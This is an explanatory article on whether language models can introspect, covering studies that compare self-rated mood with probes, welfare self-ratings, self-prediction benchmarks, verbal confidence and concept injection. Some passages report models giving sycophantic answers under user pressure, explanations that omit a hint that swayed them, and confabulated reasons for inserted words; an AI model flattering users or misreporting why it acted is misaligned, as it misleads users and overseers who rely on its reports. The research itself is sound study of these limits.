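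Eftekharizadeh looked in the activations for evidence that the hint affects the explanation even when the explanation does not mention it. In one model, intervening on a direction that identified the option the expert had named also affected the explanation. This effect was clearly larger than that of a comparable random direction, but most of it was not specific to the option the expert had named. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61–76% of it. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the intervention and the control had changed its activations by different amounts. It is still unknown whether these models had access to the cause of their answers while explaining them.

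## Ratings of mood, interest and focus compared with probes

Researchers can show that a hint swayed a model's answer by rerunning the question without the hint, but they can't measure the model's interest in a conversation this way. A probe is the closest they have to an outside measure, and its score is easiest to compare with a numerical self-report.

In a study published in March 2026, Nicolas Martorell reported that a small model's ratings of its own mood, interest, focus and impulsivity tracked the readings of probes for those states. Martorell then revised the study with Bruno Bianchi and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The revision, *Don't Ask*, cautions against using such ratings to measure those states.

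### From a question to a number

The revision covers eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. The topics were either everyday tasks or situations chosen to bring out a particular mood. After every reply, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model a question such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?", which it had to answer with a number alone. They asked on a side branch, so neither the question nor the answer entered the main conversation, as in Ding and colleagues' study of coding sessions.

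The rating they analysed is not the digit a user would see. It is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them:

rating = Σ i·P(i), for i from 0 to 9

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the digits 6, 7 and 8, the weighted average rating is 3.0 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 6.7. Software that always picks the most probable digit prints 6. If the probabilities change to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at the next turn, the average rises to 6.9, but the software still prints 6.

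The printed digits hardly varied. In the first version of the study, Llama 3.2 3B gave the same focus rating in all 40 conversations at every turn from the fourth onwards. Both versions tested a more sensitive self-report than the printed digit, which is all that chatbot users normally see.

For each state, Martorell and Bianchi built a probe from replies that the model wrote under two opposing system prompts: happy and sad, interested and bored, focused and distracted, or impulsive and planning. They checked the probes in two ways that did not involve the ratings. First, they steered each model in both directions along each probe and asked another model which reply was, for instance, happier. It chose correctly 63–97% of the time, depending on the model and state. Second, they told the models to reply in, for instance, the happiest or saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and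 scored the replies with the probes. In all 32 combinations of model and state, the scores differed in the expected direction, with happy replies scoring higher than sad ones, for example. The probes therefore detect at least the mood that a reply expresses.

### Ratings that rise while the probes fall

Averaged over the eight models, the ratings of all four states rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points between the first turn and the tenth. The probe score for impulsivity also rose, but the scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). For these three states, the ratings and the probes can't both be right about the direction of change.

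Even if ratings and probe scores follow different general trends, a reply with an unusually high probe score for interest might still come with an unusually high interest rating. Martorell and Bianchi therefore adjusted for the trend over the conversation and compared what was left. They took one probe score from the reply before the question and another from the point where the model begins its answer.

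Before the question, the rating and its probe had a significant positive association in 13 of the 32 combinations. In those 13, the probe explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the rating. After the question, the association was significant and positive in 19 combinations, where the probe explained on average 13.6%. In a simple straight-line relationship, the share explained is the square of the correlation, so these figures correspond to correlations of roughly .14 and .37. Both averages are inflated because they include only the significant combinations. Over all 32, the probe explained 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

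The contrast was largest for interest in Llama 3.1 8B. The rating was 0.88 standard deviations higher when the probe score after the question was one standard deviation higher, compared with 0.11 for the score before the question. Wellbeing was the only state whose earlier score was positively associated with the rating in all eight models, and that association was at most 0.18.

The earlier reading is an average over a whole reply, while the later one comes from a single token, so the two differ in more than timing. As a control, the researchers read the probe at the start of the assistant's next ordinary reply, after the user's real next message. The association there was close to zero, so reading the first token of a reply does not by itself explain the stronger association.

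Even the stronger association may not show that the model is reporting a state that existed earlier. The model computes its rating from the activations at the token where the probe is applied, so those activations must already differ depending on whether the answer will be a 3 or an 8. A probe for happiness may respond to that difference.

### What asking does to the probe score

The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the scores by the same median amount, so the shift is probably not like the change that reporting an emotion can cause in people. Martorell and Bianchi tried six questions, including one about how the user seemed, and on average each lowered the scores for wellbeing, interest and focus and raised the score for impulsivity.

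The format of the questions may explain this, since they all required a bare number as the answer. In the first version of the study, the system prompt for the bored assistant told the model to "keep responses minimal", while the one for the interested assistant told it to elaborate. A probe built from those replies could easily mistake a one-digit answer for boredom. Neither version tested this explanation, for example by asking for the rating at the end of a paragraph. If it is right, the question changed the kind of text the models were about to write without making them less interested in any meaningful sense.

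Besides shifting the probe scores, the rating question changed how the conversations ranked. A constant shift alone would do little harm, because it would leave the ranking intact. Probe scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of .50, so conversations that scored high at one turn tended to score high at the next. Scores after the rating question correlated at only .12 with those at the next ordinary reply, and scores after the question about length correlated at .15.

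The conversation still had some influence after the question was asked. Across conversations, the correlation between the rating and the probe score taken after the question rose from .14 at the first turn to .30 by the last four turns. That rise would be surprising if the question had completely replaced the state that preceded it.

The models may have correctly rated their state at the moment of asking, since the question said "right now", whereas the earlier score comes from the previous reply. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing that reply. This raised the association with the earlier score by at most 0.05, and the association was still no higher than 0.11 for any state.

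In an ordinary chat, which has no side branch, the question and the rating stay in the text and can influence everything that follows, as stated intentions may have done in the personality experiments. *Don't Ask* did not measure such lasting effects, so it is unknown how long the readings would stay disturbed if a user kept asking a chatbot about its mood.

### One impression for several states

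A useful rating of focus should depend on focus more than on happiness. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes, read after the question. The probe for the same state had the strongest association with the rating in 9 of the 32 combinations. With four probes to choose from, chance would give 8. Llama 3.2 3B's rating of its focus, for example, had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

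The probes overlap somewhat, but the similarity of their directions explained only about 3% of the variation in these mismatched associations. The ratings resembled each other much more than the probes did. Ratings of focus correlated at .42 with ratings of wellbeing and at .44 with ratings of interest, whereas the probe scores for these pairs before the question were practically unrelated. The models seem to have based their ratings largely on one overall impression. Still, a statistical test that shuffled the probes showed that ratings matched their own probe slightly better than expected by chance. The match was best for wellbeing, whose own probe ranked first in five of the eight models.

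The overall impression may not be of the model. In separate questions, the researchers asked how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the assistant and the user each seemed. Depending on the state, the self-rating's association was between 0.31 and 0.44 with the rating of the assistant, and between 0.27 and 0.38 with the rating of the user. For focus, the association was stronger with the rating of the user.

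Some resemblance is reasonable, because two parties to a pleasant conversation may both be in a good mood. But the same pattern would appear if a model had no access to its own state and only judged the mood of the transcript, which an outsider could do equally well. The gap between the assistant and the user did widen in larger Llama and Gemma models, which suggests that larger models distinguish the two speakers better, though they could do so by reading the text more carefully.

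### Why steering still moves the ratings

Steering gives the best evidence in favour of the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi steered each model towards each pole of a state in turn, without changing the words of the conversation. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. Averaged over the models, ratings at the two poles differed by 2.1 points for wellbeing and about one point for each of the other states. The first version of the paper reported similar shifts and concluded that they required some degree of privileged access, since the text had not changed.

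But any sufficiently strong disturbance might also move a rating. In two of the models, Martorell and Bianchi compared the probes with 20 random directions of the same size. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity moved the rating more than any random direction did. In Llama 3.2 1B, only the wellbeing probe did so. For the other three states, more than half of the random directions had a larger effect than the probe.

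The timing of the steering matters even more. In most tests, the researchers steered the model during the conversation, the question and the start of the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, they also steered during each part separately. The table shows how many points the rating differed between the two poles.

| State | Steering throughout | Steering the conversation only | Steering the question and answer only |
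|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering the model during the conversation had almost no effect on its ratings, except for focus, even though it changed the state measured by the probe by 9 to 16 times the normal standard deviation over the last reply. Nearly all of the effect on the ratings came from steering while the model was reading the question and starting to answer.

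Steering the model while it answers can change its rating without showing that the rating normally depends on the model's earlier state. Steering only during the conversation tests that connection more directly, and it hardly changed the ratings. The result for focus suggests that a little information about the earlier state can reach the rating, at least in this one model.

For a rating to be a usable measure of a state, natural variation in the state must therefore change the rating enough to stand out from everything else that affects it. A causal link alone does not ensure this. In these models, the state before the question explained one or two percent of the variation in ratings, and directions for other states mattered about as much as the direction for the state being rated. The ratings have some causal connection to the activations at the moment of answering, but they are too inaccurate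 as reports of the state before the question to meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection.

### Why the two versions disagree

The first version used 40 conversations with Llama 3.2 3B for most of its analysis. The rank correlations between ratings and probe scores, which compare only the order of the scores, were .76 for interest, .68 for wellbeing, .51 for impulsivity and .40 for focus. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations for interest and wellbeing exceeded .90. In the revision, none of the four ratings in Llama 3.2 3B had a detectable association with its probe score from before the question.

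*Don't Ask* doesn't mention the earlier results or explain the change. By its own description, the first version also took its probe scores from the reply before the question, and it calculated the ratings from the probabilities in the same way. If that description is accurate, Martorell did not get the earlier results by reading the probes after the question, where the association is strong.

The two versions use different statistics. The first pooled all 400 pairs of ratings and probe scores from its 40 conversations. If a conversation about adopting a dog has high ratings and high probe scores throughout, and one about a leaking tap has low ones, the pooled correlation will be high even if the two measures never rise and fall together within either conversation. The revision's main analysis largely removes such lasting differences between conversations.

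This probably explains only part of the drop. The first version also compared conversations at the first turn alone, and found correlations between .26 and .65. A similar calculation in the revision gave an average of .13 at the first turn and about .08 at later turns. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the revision's average covers eight models rather than one.

The probes also changed. The first version used the plain difference between average activations and combined the scores from five neighbouring layers. The revision gave less weight to activations that vary a lot within the same role, and used only one layer. It also added emotionally charged topics, which should have made a real association easier to find. Neither paper shows which of these changes mattered. Applying both procedures to the same conversations would show which did.

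The first version showed that its probes predicted the ratings better than random directions did, but ratings based on a general impression of pleasantness would also pass that test. The revision used stricter controls, comparing the probes with probes for other states, and the ratings mostly failed this comparison.

The first version's test of whether accuracy improves with model size was also partly circular. It excluded two combinations of model and state because steering had moved the rating the wrong way, which could mean the probes were faulty. The self-reports therefore helped determine which probes they were compared with. Among the remaining combinations, the share of variation explained rose from 12% in the 1B model to 61% in the 8B model. The revision kept every combination and found that the association between ratings and probe readings from before the question was no stronger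 in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

The revision deserves more trust because it uses more models and better controls. Nobody has shown that a particular error produced the original correlations, so they still need an explanation.

### Objections to the probes and the question

These comparisons assume that the probes measure something a rating should reflect, but the probes may measure only tone. In the first version, the happy assistant's system prompt was to show happiness mostly in phrasing and cadence. The revision's checks have the same limitation because they use a model to judge which reply sounds happier, and that is also a judgment of tone. A rating that differs from such a probe's result could still be right about some state that the wording doesn't show.

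But this objection does little to show that the ratings are reliable. If the probes measure tone, the models' ratings of their own happiness bore little relation even to how happy they had just sounded, which they could read in the transcript. There is still no evidence that the ratings reflect a deeper state instead.

The conversations may also have varied too little to show whether the ratings track the model's state. The emotionally charged topics were meant to widen the range, and the steering experiment widened it much further without changing most of the ratings. But steering produces activations that ordinary text might never produce, so it is not a perfect substitute for a more engaging conversation.

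The models were small by current standards, and Martorell and Bianchi ran them in compressed form, with their weights stored less precisely. The ratings didn't improve between 1 and 27 billion parameters, which gives no reason to expect accurate ratings from larger models but can't rule them out in much larger models trained differently. The study also used essentially one format, a casual request for a digit from 0 to 9. A model might reveal more in a sentence about which parts of a conversation it found repetitive, but researchers would have to turn the sentence into a number before comparing it with a probe.

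### Ratings in welfare assessments

AI companies already use numerical self-ratings on much larger models. Anthropic assesses the *welfare* of its Claude models, meaning whether they might have experiences or interests that matter morally and, if so, how well they are doing. It publishes the results in *system cards*, the reports released with new models. In automated interviews, the models rate how they feel about their circumstances on a seven-point scale.

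*Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of one of these reports, gives the scores of successive models. Claude Opus 4 averaged 3.00, Opus 4.6 averaged 3.74 and Mythos Preview averaged 3.98. Opus 4.7 scored 4.49, the highest that Anthropic had recorded. When users nudged Opus 4.7 towards distress or euphoria, its rating shifted by 0.66, compared with 1.26 for Opus 4.6.

If both figures are on the same scale, a user's nudge could still shift the rating by more than the 0.51 points that separate Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview. Resistance to nudging is desirable in a measure, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because a model that had learned to answer 4.5 every time would resist perfectly. Ratings could have risen since Opus 4 because later models are in a better condition or because post-training has changed how they talk about their circumstances, and we can't tell which from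 the ratings alone.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview lists emotion probes as a separate method alongside self-reports and behaviour. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the card's welfare chapter, the company took a correlation between the model's expressed preferences and its internal representations of emotion as one sign that the self-reports had become more reliable. This correlation is better evidence than a self-report alone. Given the results in small models, it would also be important to know whether the preferences matched the corresponding emotion better than other emotions, and whether the match existed before the interviewer asked.

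Anthropic compared self-ratings with emotion probes in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Don't Ask* calls the correlations at most moderate and notes that the company read the probes after the question. The same criticism applies to a 2026 study by Kaiser and Enderby, which compared self-reports with an internal measure also taken after asking. Small models' self-reports agreed best with readings taken after the question, so a moderate correlation with such readings may overstate how well a rating describes the model's state before the interview.

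Anthropic's results show that the interviewer can affect probe readings in a large model too. When a question to Mythos 5 began with a greeting from Anthropic's model welfare team, the probes showed more joy and tranquillity and less sadness and fear. A welfare interview that opens this way may therefore produce happier readings than a conversation with a user would. A demand for a bare number could explain the shift in the small models but not this one, because the greeting was what changed.

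An assessor could check part of this with little extra work by reading the probes before the interview begins, asking an unrelated question in the same format, and having the model rate the interviewer as well as itself. If the two ratings rose and fell together, the self-rating would probably reflect the conversation more than the model.

Anthropic still includes self-rated sentiment in its summary of Claude Opus 5's welfare, and describes the model as having a stable and mildly positive perception of its circumstances. Opus 5 hedges its answers, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, interprets as a warning not to take its self-reports at face value. He agrees with the warning, but it is also a self-report, and a model could have learned it in training as easily as a cheerful rating. Opus 5 also estimated a 41% chance that its welfare matters morally, whereas Mythos's estimate was 24%.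 No probe or behavioural test exists that could check either percentage.

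## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

Researchers can test a model's predictions about itself by having it predict its answer to a question, asking the question in a separate conversation, and comparing the two. They can't test its reports about its mood this way, because there is no known fact to compare them with. A correct prediction alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. For example, a model needs no self-knowledge to predict that it will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, because almost every model does.

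Nisbett and Wilson compared people's self-reports with strangers' guesses. The same comparison can be much stricter for models, because researchers can train the outsider. They can collect thousands of model A's answers and train both A and another model, B, to predict them. If B is at least as capable as A, but A still predicts its own new answers better, then A has apparently used information that isn't in the record of its answers.

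### Predicting the second letter of an answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced this form of the test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their response would be if they had to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should predict "u". They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and complete the sentence. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

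Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They tested them all on new kinds of prompt.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
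|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, Binder and colleagues also changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This extra training included no hypothetical questions. Where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If it had memorised a description of itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old answers.

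The researchers suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, computing the start of its answer internally and then extracting the letter. The models could not beat the simple guess when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. Simulation would explain these failures on longer answers, because a model might work out one word before it starts writing but is unlikely to work out a whole review.

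The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy. Llama correctly predicted whether it would be swayed by hints or by follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time. Both models had learned something about Llama's sycophancy.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

Even a capable, well-trained outsider can be at a disadvantage. GPT-4o has its own habits of completing sentences, which may make Llama's harder to learn. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. Song and colleagues compared each model with others ranging from very different to nearly identical, including copies that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. A model with access to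 its own internal state should describe that state better than it describes the state of a nearly identical model.

They tested 21 open models without any special training, using the probabilities that each model assigns to text as the internal measure. Take the sentences "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's preference for the first is the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

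preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. Across 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities never exceeded .25. The stated preferences matched the probabilities of closely related models just as well. The researchers found the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no correct continuation.

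These results are consistent with the earlier study, whose models also did poorly before training. The test may not have called for introspection, because "Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English that a model can properly answer from its knowledge of grammar. But the results show that a self-report can be sensible, and even related to the model's internal state, without privileged access.

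### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models with no training for the task predict themselves better than an outsider can. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four parts. The table gives the range of scores for ten models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Task | Scores |
|---|---|
| Predict a particular word of one's answer | 38–60% |
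| Predict how one will judge a moral dilemma after reasoning about it | 54–70% |
| Identify which of several similar prompts produced one's text | 36–61% |
| Write ten clues from which a fresh copy can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time, but the size of the advantage is unclear. The published scores include a "Self Introspection" row with an average of 64.2%, which five of the ten models exceed, and the researchers do not explain how they calculated it.

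The design does exclude some simple explanations. The models could not write out an answer before predicting it. The tasks were also open-ended, so a model could not succeed just by knowing the right answer. General ability is also unlikely to explain the advantage, because it appeared in both stronger and weaker models.

A more serious problem is that the outsiders had not studied the other models' answers. If a model often opens its stories with "Once", another model may fail to predict this because it has never seen those stories. Binder and colleagues trained their outsiders on such answers to remove this disadvantage. Without that training, the result may reflect habits that any observer could learn.

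The individual tasks have weaknesses too. A model asked to predict the first word can ignore the request and start answering, which is the shortcut that the second-letter question was designed to prevent. The clue game is so easy that it hardly separates the models, and anyone would guess an elephant from "trunk" and "ivory". For the prompt identification task, the main text describes five options but the appendix shows three. A score of 40% is twice chance with five options but only slightly above chance with three.

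For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for an immediate judgement, a prediction of its judgement after careful reasoning, and then the reasoned judgement, each as a pair of probabilities. The prediction was much closer to the reasoned judgement than the immediate one was. But their distance measure heavily penalises misplaced certainty. If the reasoned judgement is 60:40, an immediate judgement of 95:5 is at a distance of 0.56, while an uninformative 50:50 is at only 0.02. The prediction may therefore have been closer only because being asked to imagine careful reasoning made the model more cautious. A comparison with a constant 50:50 would have tested this.

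They looked for the mechanism in Qwen3-32B. When the model was predicting its reasoned judgement, attention in one late layer was spread more evenly over the text, a pattern they call *attention diffusion*. Copying this pattern into the run that produced the immediate judgement accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers, so attention is part of the cause, but most of the difference remains unexplained. A model could also consider more of the dilemma before answering without using any knowledge of itself.

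Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations improved predictions of its decisions more than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the possible improvement. This result has a similar limitation, because the other models were explaining their own decisions, which happened to be the same. If two doctors agreed on a diagnosis for different reasons, the second doctor's reasons would be a poor guide to what the first will decide next.

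### How a model arrives at "90% sure"

When users ask a chatbot to predict itself, they are most often asking how sure it is of an answer. The reply is a prediction of how likely the answer is to be right, and it is easy to score. A model is *calibrated* if it is right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure, about 60% of the time when it says 60%, and so on.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B produces confidence ratings. The model read a trivia question, its own short answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. The evidence suggests that it formed an estimate at the line break, before anything in the text mentioned confidence, and retrieved it later, rather than working out the rating only when it reached the request.

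In one experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break after a high-confidence answer with those from the line break after a low-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, though the question and answer had not changed. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers had no comparable effect. In another experiment, they blocked attention from the point where the model gives its rating to earlier parts of the text. Blocking attention to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, while blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

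The estimate also seems to contain information beyond the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the activations at the line break explained 38%. But the word probabilities were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of .75, compared with .71 for stated confidence.

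This is much better evidence of an internal link than we have for mood ratings, because here a state formed before the question clearly affects the report. The reports are also moderately accurate, so they come close to meeting the stricter criterion for introspection, which requires the state to affect the report through a route inside the model.

A model may predict well whether it will answer a question correctly without knowing more about its chances than an outsider does. Part of its estimate may reflect how obscure the question is, which another model can judge as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models did not consistently predict the correctness of their own answers better than other models did.

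Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that ordinary tests can hide a model's advantage in predicting its own correctness, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations for the same question. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. They gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, but none in mathematics. A model's activations may therefore hold some private information about which facts it can recall, but the study found this information with probes, and the model's own statements might not reflect it.

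### Confidence shown by choices

A model can learn from human writing how confident people sound about different subjects. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore inferred confidence from models' choices, an approach borrowed from research on animals. In the *Delegate Game*, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results the model has seen. The aim is to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model should answer the questions it can and pass the rest to its teammate.

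Ackerman tested whether these choices correlated with the model's correct answers to the same questions in an earlier test, after adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation was often positive but never above .3. It reached nearly .5 when Ackerman measured uncertainty by how widely the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers.

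Visible signs of difficulty often influenced the choices at least as much, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models passed questions with numerical answers to their teammate more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team do better than its stronger member would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

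In the *Second Chance Game*, the model sees a question from the earlier test, learns that its answer was wrong and must give a different one. It does not see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman also ran a version in which the model learned only that its response had been lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 50% in the game, it scores 38%, or 30 of a possible 80 percentage points. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

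A model could also succeed by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices more erratic. Ackerman checked for signs of each strategy, for example by testing whether the new answer was usually the model's second choice in the earlier test. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies could explain. These models probably anticipated their own answers. But an outsider might have anticipated them too, since different models often choose the same wrong answer, and the game included no outsider for comparison.

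### Confidence after a user pushes back

Most tests of confidence stop after one answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, continued the conversation with messages meant to persuade the model that its answer was wrong. They grouped answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. If a model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap is 30 points.

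On one set of trivia questions, a single persuasive message nearly doubled the gap for Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence, from 22 points to 42. The gap grew from 44 to 58 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 26 to 31 for Gemma 2 9B. On another set, Gemma's gap was already 48 points before the persuasion and hardly changed. The effect varies a good deal, and these are small, older models.

A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on the models' activations did much better, with a gap of only 2 to 9 points on the first set of questions after the persuasive message. The activations might therefore contain information about accuracy that the stated number does not reflect. But a probe can also get a small gap by matching the model's average accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time after persuasion, a probe that always outputs 60% has no gap, even though its output does not distinguish right answers from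 wrong ones.

The study shows that a model's confidence at the first turn can be a poor predictor of its confidence at the second. It can't show whether confidence becomes less accurate over 50 turns of friendly agreement, because it tested the effect of persuasion rather than conversation length and stopped each conversation once the model changed its answer.

### From a short answer to a long conversation

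Simulating the first word of an answer would not help a model with most self-checks. If Allan Brooks had asked ChatGPT whether his enthusiasm had made it less critical, ChatGPT would have had to work out what it would have written to a less enthusiastic user over hundreds of messages. Binder's models failed to predict properties of even a single film review. ChatGPT would also have had to set aside Brooks's enthusiasm while still processing the messages that expressed it.

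Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to this kind of question in *Would this change your answer?* They searched conversations, most of them from real users, for unexpected behaviour and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They then trained other models to answer questions about these kinds of edits, such as whether different names would have changed the reply. They asked each question as the next turn of the original conversation.

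Training made the models much better at predicting themselves, including on kinds of conversation they had not seen in training. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts as an outsider, did about as well. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's records as well as their own, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues found no self-prediction advantage for the more varied causes that arise in ordinary use, but they mention that another group found one for planted hints, so the evidence is mixed.

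The researchers also gave Opus three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled concepts, but none improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely showed that the feature had caused the behaviour. The causal link may be missing from the activations, or the tools may be unable to extract it.

A trained self-report can keep up with some changes in the model. In an experiment in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Qwen3-8B's behaviour shifted while it was learning to explain how hints affected its answers. Its explanations came to fit its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, as long as at least about 70% of the training examples matched its current behaviour. At 60% or below, the explanations fitted neither the current nor the original behaviour. But this training changed the model's weights, which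 a conversation doesn't do, so the result doesn't show that a self-report would keep up with the effects of a user's flattery.

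## Whether a model notices a concept placed in its activations

Researchers who compare a model's mood ratings with a probe's readings don't know what the right rating is. They can avoid this problem by creating the internal state themselves. In *concept injection*, they steer the model towards a concept such as "bread" without changing the text, then ask whether it notices anything. They know the right answer, which can't be worked out from the transcript alone.

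### How the test works

Lindsey introduced the test at Anthropic in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He obtained a direction for bread by prompting Claude with "Tell me about bread", recording the activations just before the reply, and subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words. Injecting the direction at strength 2 means adding twice this difference to the activations at one layer, for every token from just before the question to the end of the reply.

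The model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some of the trials. It was then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, and named the right concept. The order matters because the injection itself can make the model write the word. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. The trial counted as a failure because anyone reading the reply could have drawn the same conclusion.

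Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of 50 randomly chosen words at the best injection strength and layer. That layer was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Picking the best settings after seeing the results tends to inflate the success rate, and 20% of 50 is only ten successes. But a slightly different prompt gave 18%, so the result was not due to chance in a single run.

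Claude usually didn't notice weak injections, while very strong ones dominated its reply. When "vegetables" was injected strongly, Claude wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes Claude denied detecting an injection in a reply that the injection had visibly affected: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The injections might have made Claude more inclined to say yes. To test this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude did not say yes more often. Claude might also have claimed to detect an injection so that it could talk about the concept. The prompt that gave 18% checked for this by inviting Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

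Another experiment tested whether the model was mistaking an injection for something it had read. Lindsey injected an unrelated word while Claude read a sentence. Claude could often repeat the sentence exactly, and could often give the injected word when asked what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models did much better than chance, though removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models considerably worse.

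### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The first three require the report to be accurate and the state to have caused it by a route inside the model. Together they amount to Comșa and Shanahan's definition with the stricter rule about the route.

The fourth condition is that the model must represent that it is in a state before it reports that state. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while steering it towards the word "love". It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because steering has made that word the most probable. The report is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model produced it without first representing that it was in that state. This is less likely to happen when the model is asked whether there is an injected thought, because steering it towards "bread" does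 not in itself make "yes" more probable. Lindsey regards correct answers to this question as indirect evidence that the fourth condition is met, but does not claim to have demonstrated it.

Even a successful reply may be partly confabulated. Claude often added that the thought felt intrusive or stood out unnaturally, descriptions the prompt could easily have suggested. The experiment can confirm only Claude's claims that something was injected and which concept it was.

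### Asking the model whether it meant what it said

A self-check is usually about something that has already happened in the conversation, and one of Lindsey's experiments tested this case. He showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". At the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

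Claude could have worked this out from the text, because "bread" is a strange response to a sentence that has nothing to do with food. To find out whether earlier activations also mattered, Lindsey injected the bread direction while Claude was processing the sentence, before the inserted reply. The transcript was unchanged, but Claude became more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case the reason was so far-fetched that Claude backed away from it.

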